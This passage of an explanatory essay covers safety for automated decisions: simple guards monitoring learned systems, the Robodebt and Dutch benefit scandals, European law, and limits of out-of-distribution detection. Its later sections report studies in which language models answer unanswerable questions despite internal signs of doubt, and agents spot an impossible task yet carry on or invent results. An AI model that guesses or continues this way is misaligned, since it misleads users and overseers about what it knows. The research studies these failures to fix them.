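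A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the solution will be for the robot to ask its designer follow-up questions. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes such a procedure, in which the system asks the user about situations where its uncertainty is high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method also fails if the robot's set of possible goals contains nothing close to the true one, and the 2017 version considers only goals that are weighted sums of measured features.

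The cautious plan also depends on a baseline. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to calculate such a plan, including using the worst case for each situation or for a whole path, and comparing the plan with a reference behaviour. If the reference is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. In the 2017 tests, a reference based on typical behaviour on the test grounds worked best. For the housing office, the choice of baseline is again between last month's payment and no payment.

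### Guards around the learned part

Engineers have long had to build safe aircraft and power stations from parts that can fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for treating AI as another part that can fail. They contrast this with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, which tries to make the AI itself reliable through training, testing and internal safeguards.

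Their case starts with the limits of testing. Catastrophic failures of an airliner must be rarer than about one per billion hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about 50%. Showing by testing alone that a system meets the airliner standard would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. By comparison, the 1,000 correct decisions in the earlier housing office example supported an error limit of just under 1%.

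Aviation solves this problem by combining tests with a detailed understanding of the design. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults, the same test can support a prediction that covers about ten times as long a period. Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody can yet justify such confidence for a learned system, because nobody understands well enough how it works internally.

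Proponents of this view would therefore have a simple program monitor the complex learned system and take over if the system is about to cross a safety limit. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs and tests on the simple program. For example, a learned pilot may fly a drone freely within a permitted block of airspace. If the drone is about to leave, a conventional navigation system detects this and a conventional guidance system takes control, however confident the learned pilot is.

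A housing office could require a caseworker's approval before its software stops more than 500 payments in a day. A few lines of ordinary code could enforce this. If a faulty update then tried to stop 40,000 payments overnight, 500 families would lose money instead of 40,000. The limit wouldn't help those 500, or anyone the software wrongly refused on a normal day, because ordinary code can count payments but can't tell whether a claimant qualifies.

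Designers can also specify the conditions in which a system may operate, known as its operational design domain. A car might be allowed to drive itself on motorways but not in city streets. When it leaves those conditions, it must hand over control or make a minimal-risk stop, which means stopping in the safest place it can reach. Railways use the same idea when a failed train stops on the track. The part of the car that recognises the permitted conditions must be reliable, or the car may keep driving where it should not.

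### When the guard has to see

The drone's guard needs only the drone's position, but a car's guard has to recognise people and vehicles, which usually requires machine learning. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification, from vehicle to "other", then to bicycle, unknown and bicycle again. It therefore never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked the car's plans against the same model of the road would have relied on the same errors.

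A simpler guard could use radar and emergency braking without any learned perception, which would make it easier to verify but crude. The American Automobile Association found in tests that current emergency braking systems are somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions. A sensitive guard may also brake hard for harmless objects. Bloomfield and Rushby say they are "torn" between crude guards that they can verify and better ones without that assurance.

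One proposal is to use several layers of control, as nuclear power stations do. The ordinary control system runs the plant, a second system steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if those limits fail. The second system can be useful without being perfect, because it is there to make expensive emergency shutdowns rare. In a car, a cautious learned system could change lanes early to avoid an unidentified object, so that the simple emergency brake rarely had to act. Engineers could also build a separate cautious system for each set of conditions, such as dense traffic or motorways, and use a reliable detector to choose between them.

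Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers can overstate how safe they are together. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no practical way to prove independence, because some situations are hard for every system. They therefore rely on the simple guard for the strongest safety claims and on the learned layers to reduce how often it intervenes.

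### What caution depends on

When an agent asks a mentor for help, its guarantees are only as good as the mentor. If caseworkers get 5% of claims wrong, an agent that matches them will make 50,000 mistakes in a million claims. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the system. The mentor's role matters too. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor who watches and intervenes may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one she would never have carried out herself. Their agent instead lets the mentor choose the action.

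A more awkward objection is that these theorems bring back self-estimates in another form, because the agent needs an accurate measure of how similar two cases are instead of an accurate confidence score. If the office's form records only a weekly housing cost, the claimant on the canal boat may look identical to a tenant, so the agent would not ask. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. They normally carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would be misleading. The reply is that the agent only needs a way to detect unfamiliar cases, not a full description of what makes cases similar. That is easier, but the guarantee requires the agent to do it perfectly, which the paper calls a major open problem. Guards like the drone's avoid the objection because they check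 a position or an amount directly.

Caution can also make a system useless. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in which agents that always planned for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Their own agent ignores very improbable models, and they show that it can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. This suggests that caution need not make a system useless, but it gives little indication of how many claims a cautious system would leave for caseworkers.

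A guard needs something safe to do when it takes over. Stopping works for a train but not for an aircraft in flight, and a stationary robotaxi can obstruct an ambulance. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard will work. For instance, a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own track, where it would not need to recognise other traffic. A housing office's software could similarly fall back on repeating last month's payment until a person had reviewed the claim, but somebody with authority over the benefit would have to approve the rule and its cost.

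## The view that institutions should set the limits and some decisions should not be automated

People who take an institutional view want outside bodies to settle which decisions an agency may automate, what it must prove beforehand and how claimants can challenge the results. They start by questioning whether software should judge claims at all. A housing office has already assumed that it should when it sets a confidence threshold, passes the hard claims to caseworkers and caps the number of payments its software may stop in a day.

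### Decisions based on a person's predicted future

Wang and colleagues object to predictive optimisation, their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then basing an institution's decision about that person on the prediction. COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example. The housing office would also be using predictive optimisation if it turned people away because a model predicted they were likely to fall behind on the rent. The term does not cover software that applies written eligibility rules, such as a check on whether a claimant qualifies this month, because such software involves neither learning nor prediction.

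Predictive models appeal to officials because they no longer have to argue over which circumstances should count. They name an outcome, and whatever predicts it best becomes the policy. Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, papers and other documents, found 47 possible examples, and tested eight important ones against seven objections. The objections include distribution shift and the mismatch between what a model predicts and what the agency cares about.

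Another is that a correct prediction doesn't show what to do. Suppose the office can pay for support workers for 100 tenants at risk of eviction. In one group of 100, each tenant has a 90% chance of eviction, which support would cut to 88%. In another group of 100, each has a 40% chance, which support would cut to 10%. Helping the first group would prevent two evictions on average, and helping the second would prevent 30. These predictions are already correct, so improving their accuracy would not help the office choose. Abstention could make the choice worse. A system that abstains below 80% confidence would act only on the first group, because it is 90% confident that each tenant in that group will be evicted but only 60% confident that each tenant in the second will not.

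A prediction can also become wrong because a hospital acts on it. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of readmission. The pattern was real, because hospitals put these patients in intensive care more often, and the better treatment there reduced their risk. A hospital that gave them ordinary care because of their low scores would remove the cause of the low risk. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* calls such predictions self-defeating prophecies. The algorithm's confidence could be high and well calibrated until the hospital acted on the prediction. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) therefore argues for building and testing such systems as interventions instead of as isolated prediction tasks.

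Good calibration does not make error rates equal across groups either, unless the groups have the same overall risk or the predictions are perfect. Suppose a tool gives every tenant either an 80% or a 20% chance of falling behind on the rent, and these figures are exactly right for each of two groups of 1,000. In the first group, 500 tenants get the high figure and 100 of them would have paid on time, which is 20% of that group's 500 reliable tenants. In the second group, 200 get the high figure and 40 of them would have paid on time, which is about 6% of that group's 680 reliable tenants. The tool therefore wrongly marks reliable tenants as risky more than three times as often in the first group.

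Abstention is a better answer to the objection that people's futures are hard to predict. COMPAS had 137 pieces of information about each defendant, but a simple formula using two was nearly as good, and people with little or no expertise in criminal justice were just as accurate. Epic, a healthcare software company, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the company, the tool would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 76–83% of the time. A 2021 study found that it did so 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Accurate confidence scores would reveal such weaknesses, and the system could then abstain on most cases. Somebody would still have to decide those cases, and may not predict them any better. For scarce resources such as college places, Wang and colleagues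 suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

The last two objections concern how people respond to the decisions. To contest a decision, a person needs an explanation of it, access to the data behind it and somebody with the power to correct it. Providing these uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save, and none of the eight systems seemed to provide them adequately. People also adapt their behaviour to the way they are scored. One proposal would have allocated kidneys according to how long each patient was likely to live after a transplant. Patients would have had a better chance of getting one if their own kidneys failed at a younger age, which would have given them less reason to look after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed.

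Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation should count as illegitimate until its developers show otherwise, and they offer 27 questions for developers to answer. They demand more of systems used for detention before trial than of those used for holiday advertising. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms.

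Wang and colleagues found some support for all 56 combinations of system and objection, but in their February 2023 draft they rated that support as partial or circumstantial in 34 of them, in some cases because developers disclose so little. They picked the eight systems for their importance, so the results don't show how common these flaws are elsewhere. The evidence is enough to justify asking developers for proof, which is all they propose, but not a general ban.

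### Robodebt

Supporters of this view worry about automation that follows fixed rules as well as automation that uses learned predictions. Robodebt, a debt recovery scheme that became Australia's best-known automation failure, used a fixed rule and no machine learning.

Australian law bases income support on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office's records show what employers reported, often only as a total for the year. Officials had long compared these totals with the earnings people declared, and each year they reviewed about 20,000 of the files with the largest discrepancies. An officer would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. In 2015 the government began to automate this work, starting with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

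According to the official inquiry's overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the scheme's software directed people to go online and explain any discrepancy. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread their pay evenly over the period the employer had reported and treated the average as their income for each fortnight.

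Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $400 a fortnight for the second half. She truthfully declares no earnings while on the benefit. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight.

1. Her employer correctly reports that she earned $13,000 during the year.
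2. The software divides this by 26 and gets $500 a fortnight.
3. That is $350 over the limit, so the software reduces her benefit by $175 for each fortnight.
4. Over 13 fortnights on the benefit, this produces a debt of $2,275. A 10% penalty, which Robodebt also charged, raises it to $2,502.50.

The employer's figure, the student's declaration and the arithmetic are all correct, and the software could have assigned 100% confidence to each, but she owes nothing. Suppose a man earned $500 in every fortnight of the year and hid it while he was on the benefit for the same 13 fortnights. He does owe $2,275, but his records contain the same annual total and the same declaration of no earnings, so no confidence score based on them could distinguish him from the student. If officers had checked a sample of debts against payslips, a score trained on the results might have been low for both of them,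 but the office would already have known from those checks that its rule was unsound.

Social security expert Peter Whiteford says in ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that the Robodebt scheme assumed many people had stable earnings all year, although experts had long known this was false. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the inquiry into the scheme called its automation "a system of business rules" and described it as extremely rigid.

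In September 2016 the department went from a limited release to about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had once reviewed that many files in a year. It had not properly evaluated its pilots, in which only about 40% of people made contact. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Some of the debts went back more than five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

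Australia already had most of the safeguards that an institutional view relies on. In 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging people's income might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled some debts because averaging alone could not prove them, but the department corrected those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the method was not permissible, and the department never had the advice finalised.

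In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the four other people it investigated.

The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019, after two court challenges and advice from its Solicitor-General that such averages could not prove a debt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but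 AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reports that the scheme cost the government about A$565 million. In June 2026, the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) dealt with a new settlement after the inquiry had uncovered new evidence.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal involved a predictive algorithm for detecting fraud. According to Wang and colleagues, the authorities introduced it in 2013, and the 30,000 wrongly accused parents faced debts of up to hundreds of thousands of euros.

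The algorithm helped to determine who came under suspicion, but much of the size of the debts was due to a harsh rule. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs, and the tax authority could reclaim the whole allowance if they failed to prove that they had paid their full share. A family that had received €10,000 and could not prove it had paid €200 of its own share might have to repay all €10,000. An algorithm that was better at finding mistakes in paperwork would have exposed more families to this rule. Even a well-calibrated algorithm that was right about the missing €200 could have led to a ruinous debt.

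A Dutch parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. The committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned the following month.

### What European law requires

As adopted in 2016, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies to fixed rules like Robodebt's as well as to machine learning.

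The exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents or if EU or national law authorises it. With a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A benefits office would normally need a law that authorises the automation, and that law must contain suitable safeguards.

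Organisations might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on whatever the software recommends. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks. SCHUFA did not decide who got a loan, but the court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on a finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

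The judgment concerned lending, but the same reasoning could apply to a housing office whose caseworkers nearly always accept the software's recommendation. To stay outside Article 22, an office would need caseworkers who make the decisions themselves.

A right to contest a decision helps only people who use it. Robodebt let people correct their figures and appeal, but most people in the pilots never made contact, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. If 60% of people who receive a false debt never respond, even a perfect appeals process will leave their debts in place.

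The EU's AI Act puts duties on the organisations that build and use AI systems, so its protection depends less on the people affected. It classes some systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Giving people these powers does not guarantee that they will catch the system's errors.

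This duty is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for benefits systems and other uses on the same list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The regulation attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisors. High-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that introduces a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied.

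The Act may not cover a system like Robodebt, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The privacy regulation and ordinary administrative law matter more for that kind of system.

### The case for automating anyway

Supporters of automation reply that its critics compare software with an ideal official. Two caseworkers may decide the same claim differently, and neither may be able to give the real reason. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that writing down a decision rule precisely can make discrimination easier to see, as the controversy over COMPAS showed. When an office finds a fault in its software, it can correct every later decision with one change, while retraining thousands of officials is slow and may not work.

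Refusing to automate decisions also harms people, although they are harder to identify. Suppose the housing office has 200,000 hours of caseworkers' time a year. At twenty minutes a claim, they can decide 600,000 of its million claims, so a ban on automation would leave 400,000 families waiting. People can lose their homes because of delays as well as wrong refusals. A rule against AI in medicine would have kept it out of the Swedish breast screening trial, in which radiologists with AI support found more cancers with far fewer readings of the scans.

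Even the report of the Robodebt inquiry, quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, says that automated systems can make administrative decisions more consistent, accurate and transparent "when done well". *Automated decision-making*, by the Australian law firm Hall & Wilcox, suggests that full automation may be preferable in simple cases where someone is eligible for a benefit, visa or payment.

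Some economists go further and argue that many policy decisions need only a good prediction. Their standard example is whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the chance of rain, so an accurate forecast is enough. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not come across a real policy problem this simple. A bail decision, for example, can change whether the defendant reoffends.

They also argue that an official's intuition is not the only alternative to machine learning. Legislators can debate and publish rules based on categories, such as income and household size, and agencies can test whether those rules work. For many tasks, a well-designed formula that people can work out by hand is about as accurate as a learned model. Their objection does not apply to breast screening, because the software looks for a disease that is already there.

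The office could partly solve the problem of waiting families by automating straightforward grants and leaving refusals and debts to people. If 700,000 of its claims are clear grants, caseworkers have 300,000 left, which would take 100,000 hours, well within the office's staff capacity. Wrong grants would still cause harm if the office later demanded the money back, so it would also need a rule about who pays for its mistakes.

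The critics' best answer to the claim that a measured system can be corrected is that measurement helps only if somebody has both the power and a reason to act on it. By January 2017 the Australian department knew how many of its debts came from averaging, and newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably false debts, but the department continued the practice for almost three more years. The inquiry therefore recommended giving people a clear way to have decisions reviewed, with explanations in plain language, and opening the rules and algorithms to independent experts.

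Such reforms depend on the same institutions that failed to stop Robodebt. Neither the Ombudsman nor the tribunal had stopped it by the time two benefit recipients took the government to court in 2019. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, wrote that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day. Limits set by institutions are therefore weakest when a government wants the savings.

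## Can a system tell when a case lies beyond its competence?

A confidence threshold helps only if confidence is lower for the cases the system handles badly. The office can check this on old claims, but not on claims unlike any it has seen. Theorists have proved that no method can detect such cases in general, although some methods work when the cases meet certain conditions. Tests have also shown that a language model can register that a task is impossible and still attempt it.

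### Why no detector works on everything

An out-of-distribution detector learns only from familiar cases, then must label each incoming case as familiar or new. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when this can work. They call detection learnable if some method approaches the best possible detector as the number of familiar examples grows, whatever the familiar and new cases are.

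A system can't reliably learn the best way to detect unfamiliar cases from past familiar ones if the two kinds can look the same. Suppose an office has handled many claims from taxi drivers but none from couriers on a new type of contract. The couriers fill in the form exactly as the taxi drivers do, but the law treats them differently. The best detector would label all claims with these details familiar if couriers sent in 1% of them, but new if couriers sent in 90%. The office can't work out the couriers' share from its past claims, even with a million more of them, because none came from couriers. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for detectors that only rank cases by how unusual they look, so a better threshold alone wouldn't solve the problem.

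Detection can fail even without overlap. Suppose past claims show weekly housing costs of £100, £110 and £120, and a new claim shows £105. That may be an ordinary cost the office has not yet seen, or one that occurs only in a new kind of claim. The records fit both possibilities, so either classification of £105 would be wrong under one of them. More records narrow the gaps but never close them all if a cost can take any value. For fully connected neural networks, a basic and common type, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A form with 40 yes-or-no questions meets that condition, but it has about 1.1 trillion possible sets of answers, so the guarantee could require far more claims than any office will receive.

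*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that guaranteed detection becomes possible with an extra assumption, that every case of a new kind lies more than a known distance from every familiar one. The detector accepts a case as familiar only if it is within that distance of a past case. If the distance is £20 and the office has seen costs of £100 and £150, it can accept £110 but must flag £125, which may be a false alarm. The detector never accepts a new kind of claim, and its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as past claims fill the gaps. If the office also knows how wide the range of familiar claims is, it can calculate in advance how many past claims it needs for a given error rate.

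Their other main condition is that the two kinds do not overlap and that the frequency of one of them changes gradually from one value to the next, with a known limit on how steeply. These conditions are plausible for photographs of clearly different subjects, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on standard tests because the test data have such properties. Benefit claims are less likely to meet the conditions. On a form that records only a weekly cost, a canal boat's mooring fee looks like any rent, so the distance between a mooring claim and an ordinary rent claim can be zero. The office would gain more from adding a question about the type of home than from buying a better detector.

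### A guarantee for each person

Conformal prediction guarantees that its sets will contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, but only on average across all cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how much a drug should lower their blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients.

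Patients would prefer a 95% chance that their own range is right. Earlier researchers had proved that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee this only by giving ranges that are infinitely wide on average. A doctor has probably never seen a new patient's exact age, weight, symptoms and family history together. If she assumes nothing, this patient might respond differently from even the most similar people she has treated, so no finite range is safe. If the exact combination recurs, however, she can learn from the earlier patients who had it.

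Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker guarantee, which is 95% conformal coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. The doctor can meet it crudely by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. Her ranges will then be wrong for about 5,000 people in a million, and even if all 5,000 belonged to one group of 100,000, the ranges would still be right for 95% of that group. However, 99.5% ranges are usually much wider than 95% ranges, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this crude one.

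The difficulty comes from the words "every group", which cover any set of people, however arbitrary. If the office names its groups in advance, it can calibrate each one separately. At 95% conformal coverage each group needs at least 19 calibration claims, so 50 groups need at least 950. Barber and colleagues also give a method that covers groups of similar people, such as everyone within a certain distance of a given patient. It works well if the number of measurements is small compared with the number of past cases. A third option is to assume that outcomes change gradually between similar people. The guarantee then nearly holds for each individual once there are enough data. None of these methods helps the claimant on the canal boat if nobody created a group for boats.

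Similar results hold for confidence itself. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several proofs that, without assumptions, nobody can draw useful conclusions about the average outcome among people who share a given set of details. If the outcome is 1 for claimants who qualify and 0 for the rest, that average is the probability that a claimant with those details qualifies, which Chow's rule uses.

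### Tests that a faulty system can pass

Thorough testing before use can fail to show whether a system can tell when a case lies beyond its competence, however many test cases there are, as Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. Suppose a claim form has a box for foreign pensions that nobody ticked on any test claim. One program ignores the box, and another is identical except that it refuses anyone who ticks it. The two give the same answers with the same confidence on all the test claims, so they score the same on accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage. Their answers differ only when people with foreign pensions start to apply.

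The proof shows that such a pair of programs can exist, but it doesn't show that such faults are common in real software. The result matters most to an agency that buys software and can see only its answers. Shakhovska and colleagues recommend examining how the model reaches its decisions, which may require the vendor to allow an outside audit. The agency can also monitor incoming claims, since a sudden change in which boxes are ticked is easy to notice. In their experiments, using a monitor to decide when to abstain cut errors by 28%, though the monitor saw only the incoming data and not the right answers. On texts about climate change, its readings also tracked changes in the error rate up to six years ahead.

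### Questions that have no answer

Language models can also go beyond their competence when people ask them questions that nobody could answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had no known answer, some rested on a false premise and some left out a necessary fact. One question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose, without giving the dog's weight.

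Models were nearly perfect at abstaining on one set of questions widely known to be unanswered, but they almost never abstained on medical cases with missing details. Model size made little difference, and the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. It fell even in mathematics and science, the focus of the extra training. When one of these models was given more room to reason, its accuracy on ordinary problems rose while its abstention stayed flat or fell. In another family of models, abstention worsened during the training stage that rewarded answers software could verify as correct. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument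 that such rewards encourage guessing.

The models' written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from their final answers. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model. The scores are approximate because another language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched people's on 88% of a sample. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and o1, are now old and none is close to the current leaders, so the results are better evidence about the effects of a kind of training than about the abilities of today's models.

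Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested whether models' internal activity shows that a problem is unsolvable, even when the models try to answer it. They gave five small open models mathematics problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for instance by deleting key information, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using only the model's internal activity as it reasoned. By the end of the reasoning, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for most of the models, but the models themselves declined to answer between 17% and 54% of the unsolvable problems.

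The models therefore had information about whether a problem was solvable, but it often failed to affect their answers. Liu and colleagues tried to use this information with a method that monitors a model's internal activity and steers it towards abstaining when the probe suggests that a problem is unsolvable.

| Model | Unsolvable problems declined, before | After | Solvable problems right, before | After |
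|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

This is a large gain for a small loss of accuracy, but I hesitate to expect as much from a benefits office's system.

 

The probes had learned from 2,000 pairs of problems with the same five kinds of defect as the test problems, and nobody has such a collection for defects that have not turned up yet. False alarms are also a problem when unanswerable questions are rare. If 100 of 10,000 questions are unanswerable and a probe classifies 80% of each kind correctly, it will flag 80 unanswerable questions and 1,980 answerable ones, so only about one flag in 26 will be correct.

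### Knowing more and guessing less

Newer models make far fewer factual mistakes, and a benchmark called AA-Omniscience helps to show why. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models have to answer from memory, and their instructions say that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. With c correct answers, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the benchmark reports three figures:

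- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy measures how much a model knows. The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it doesn't get right. The index combines the two by subtracting a point for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

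In November 2025 the highest index was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models tested. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The new version is harder for most models because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. In the table, figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

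| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | about 31% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026, new version) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

The last row is calculated from the model's accuracy and index. The index is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67 imply that 12% of the answers were wrong. The model failed to give a fully correct answer to 21% of the questions, so it gave a wrong answer to about 57% of those. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere between 51% and 63%.

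Users get far fewer wrong answers from Fable 5.2. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about 13% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 46% of Claude 4.1 Opus's. Yet when Fable 5.2 lacked the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time. Its advantage comes from knowing more, and there is no sign that it is better at recognising what it does not know. The two hallucination rates are not strictly comparable, because the questions changed and the ones a strong model still cannot answer correctly may be unusually misleading.

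Other models do much better on this measure. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. If Fable 5.2 had the same rate and kept its accuracy, fewer than 1% of its answers would be wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the next lowest rate, at 8%, so a model does not need much knowledge to avoid guessing. A low rate is not enough by itself, since a model that never answered would have a rate of zero.

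The right balance between answering and abstaining depends on how much harm a mistake does. If the penalty for a wrong answer were nine points instead of one, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 and would score higher by abstaining on everything, although it might answer more cautiously if its instructions stated that penalty. Developers now have some reason to improve this balance. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the weight in its overall ranking of models and the hallucination rate another 5%, which is a step towards the scoring that Kalai and colleagues wanted.

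### Agents that notice an obstacle and carry on

An agent may discover only halfway through a task that it cannot be done. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary computer tasks so that nobody could properly complete them. In one, the agent has to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. An agent based on GPT-5.5 got full marks if it identified the obstacle, invented nothing, stopped the task on its own and gave the right reason for stopping.

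The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks (84.4%) but got full marks in only 26 (40.6%). In the 28 tasks where it identified the obstacle but missed full marks, it sometimes carried on anyway and sometimes stopped for the wrong reason. An office that tested only whether its agent could spot impossible tasks would greatly overestimate how well it handles them.

Chen and colleagues then used software to search for better versions of the model's harness, meaning the instructions, control steps and stopping rules around it. Unlike the fallback training described earlier, this did not change the model itself. On the 64 tasks used in the search, the share that earned full marks rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. They did not test the improved harness on new impossible tasks of this kind.

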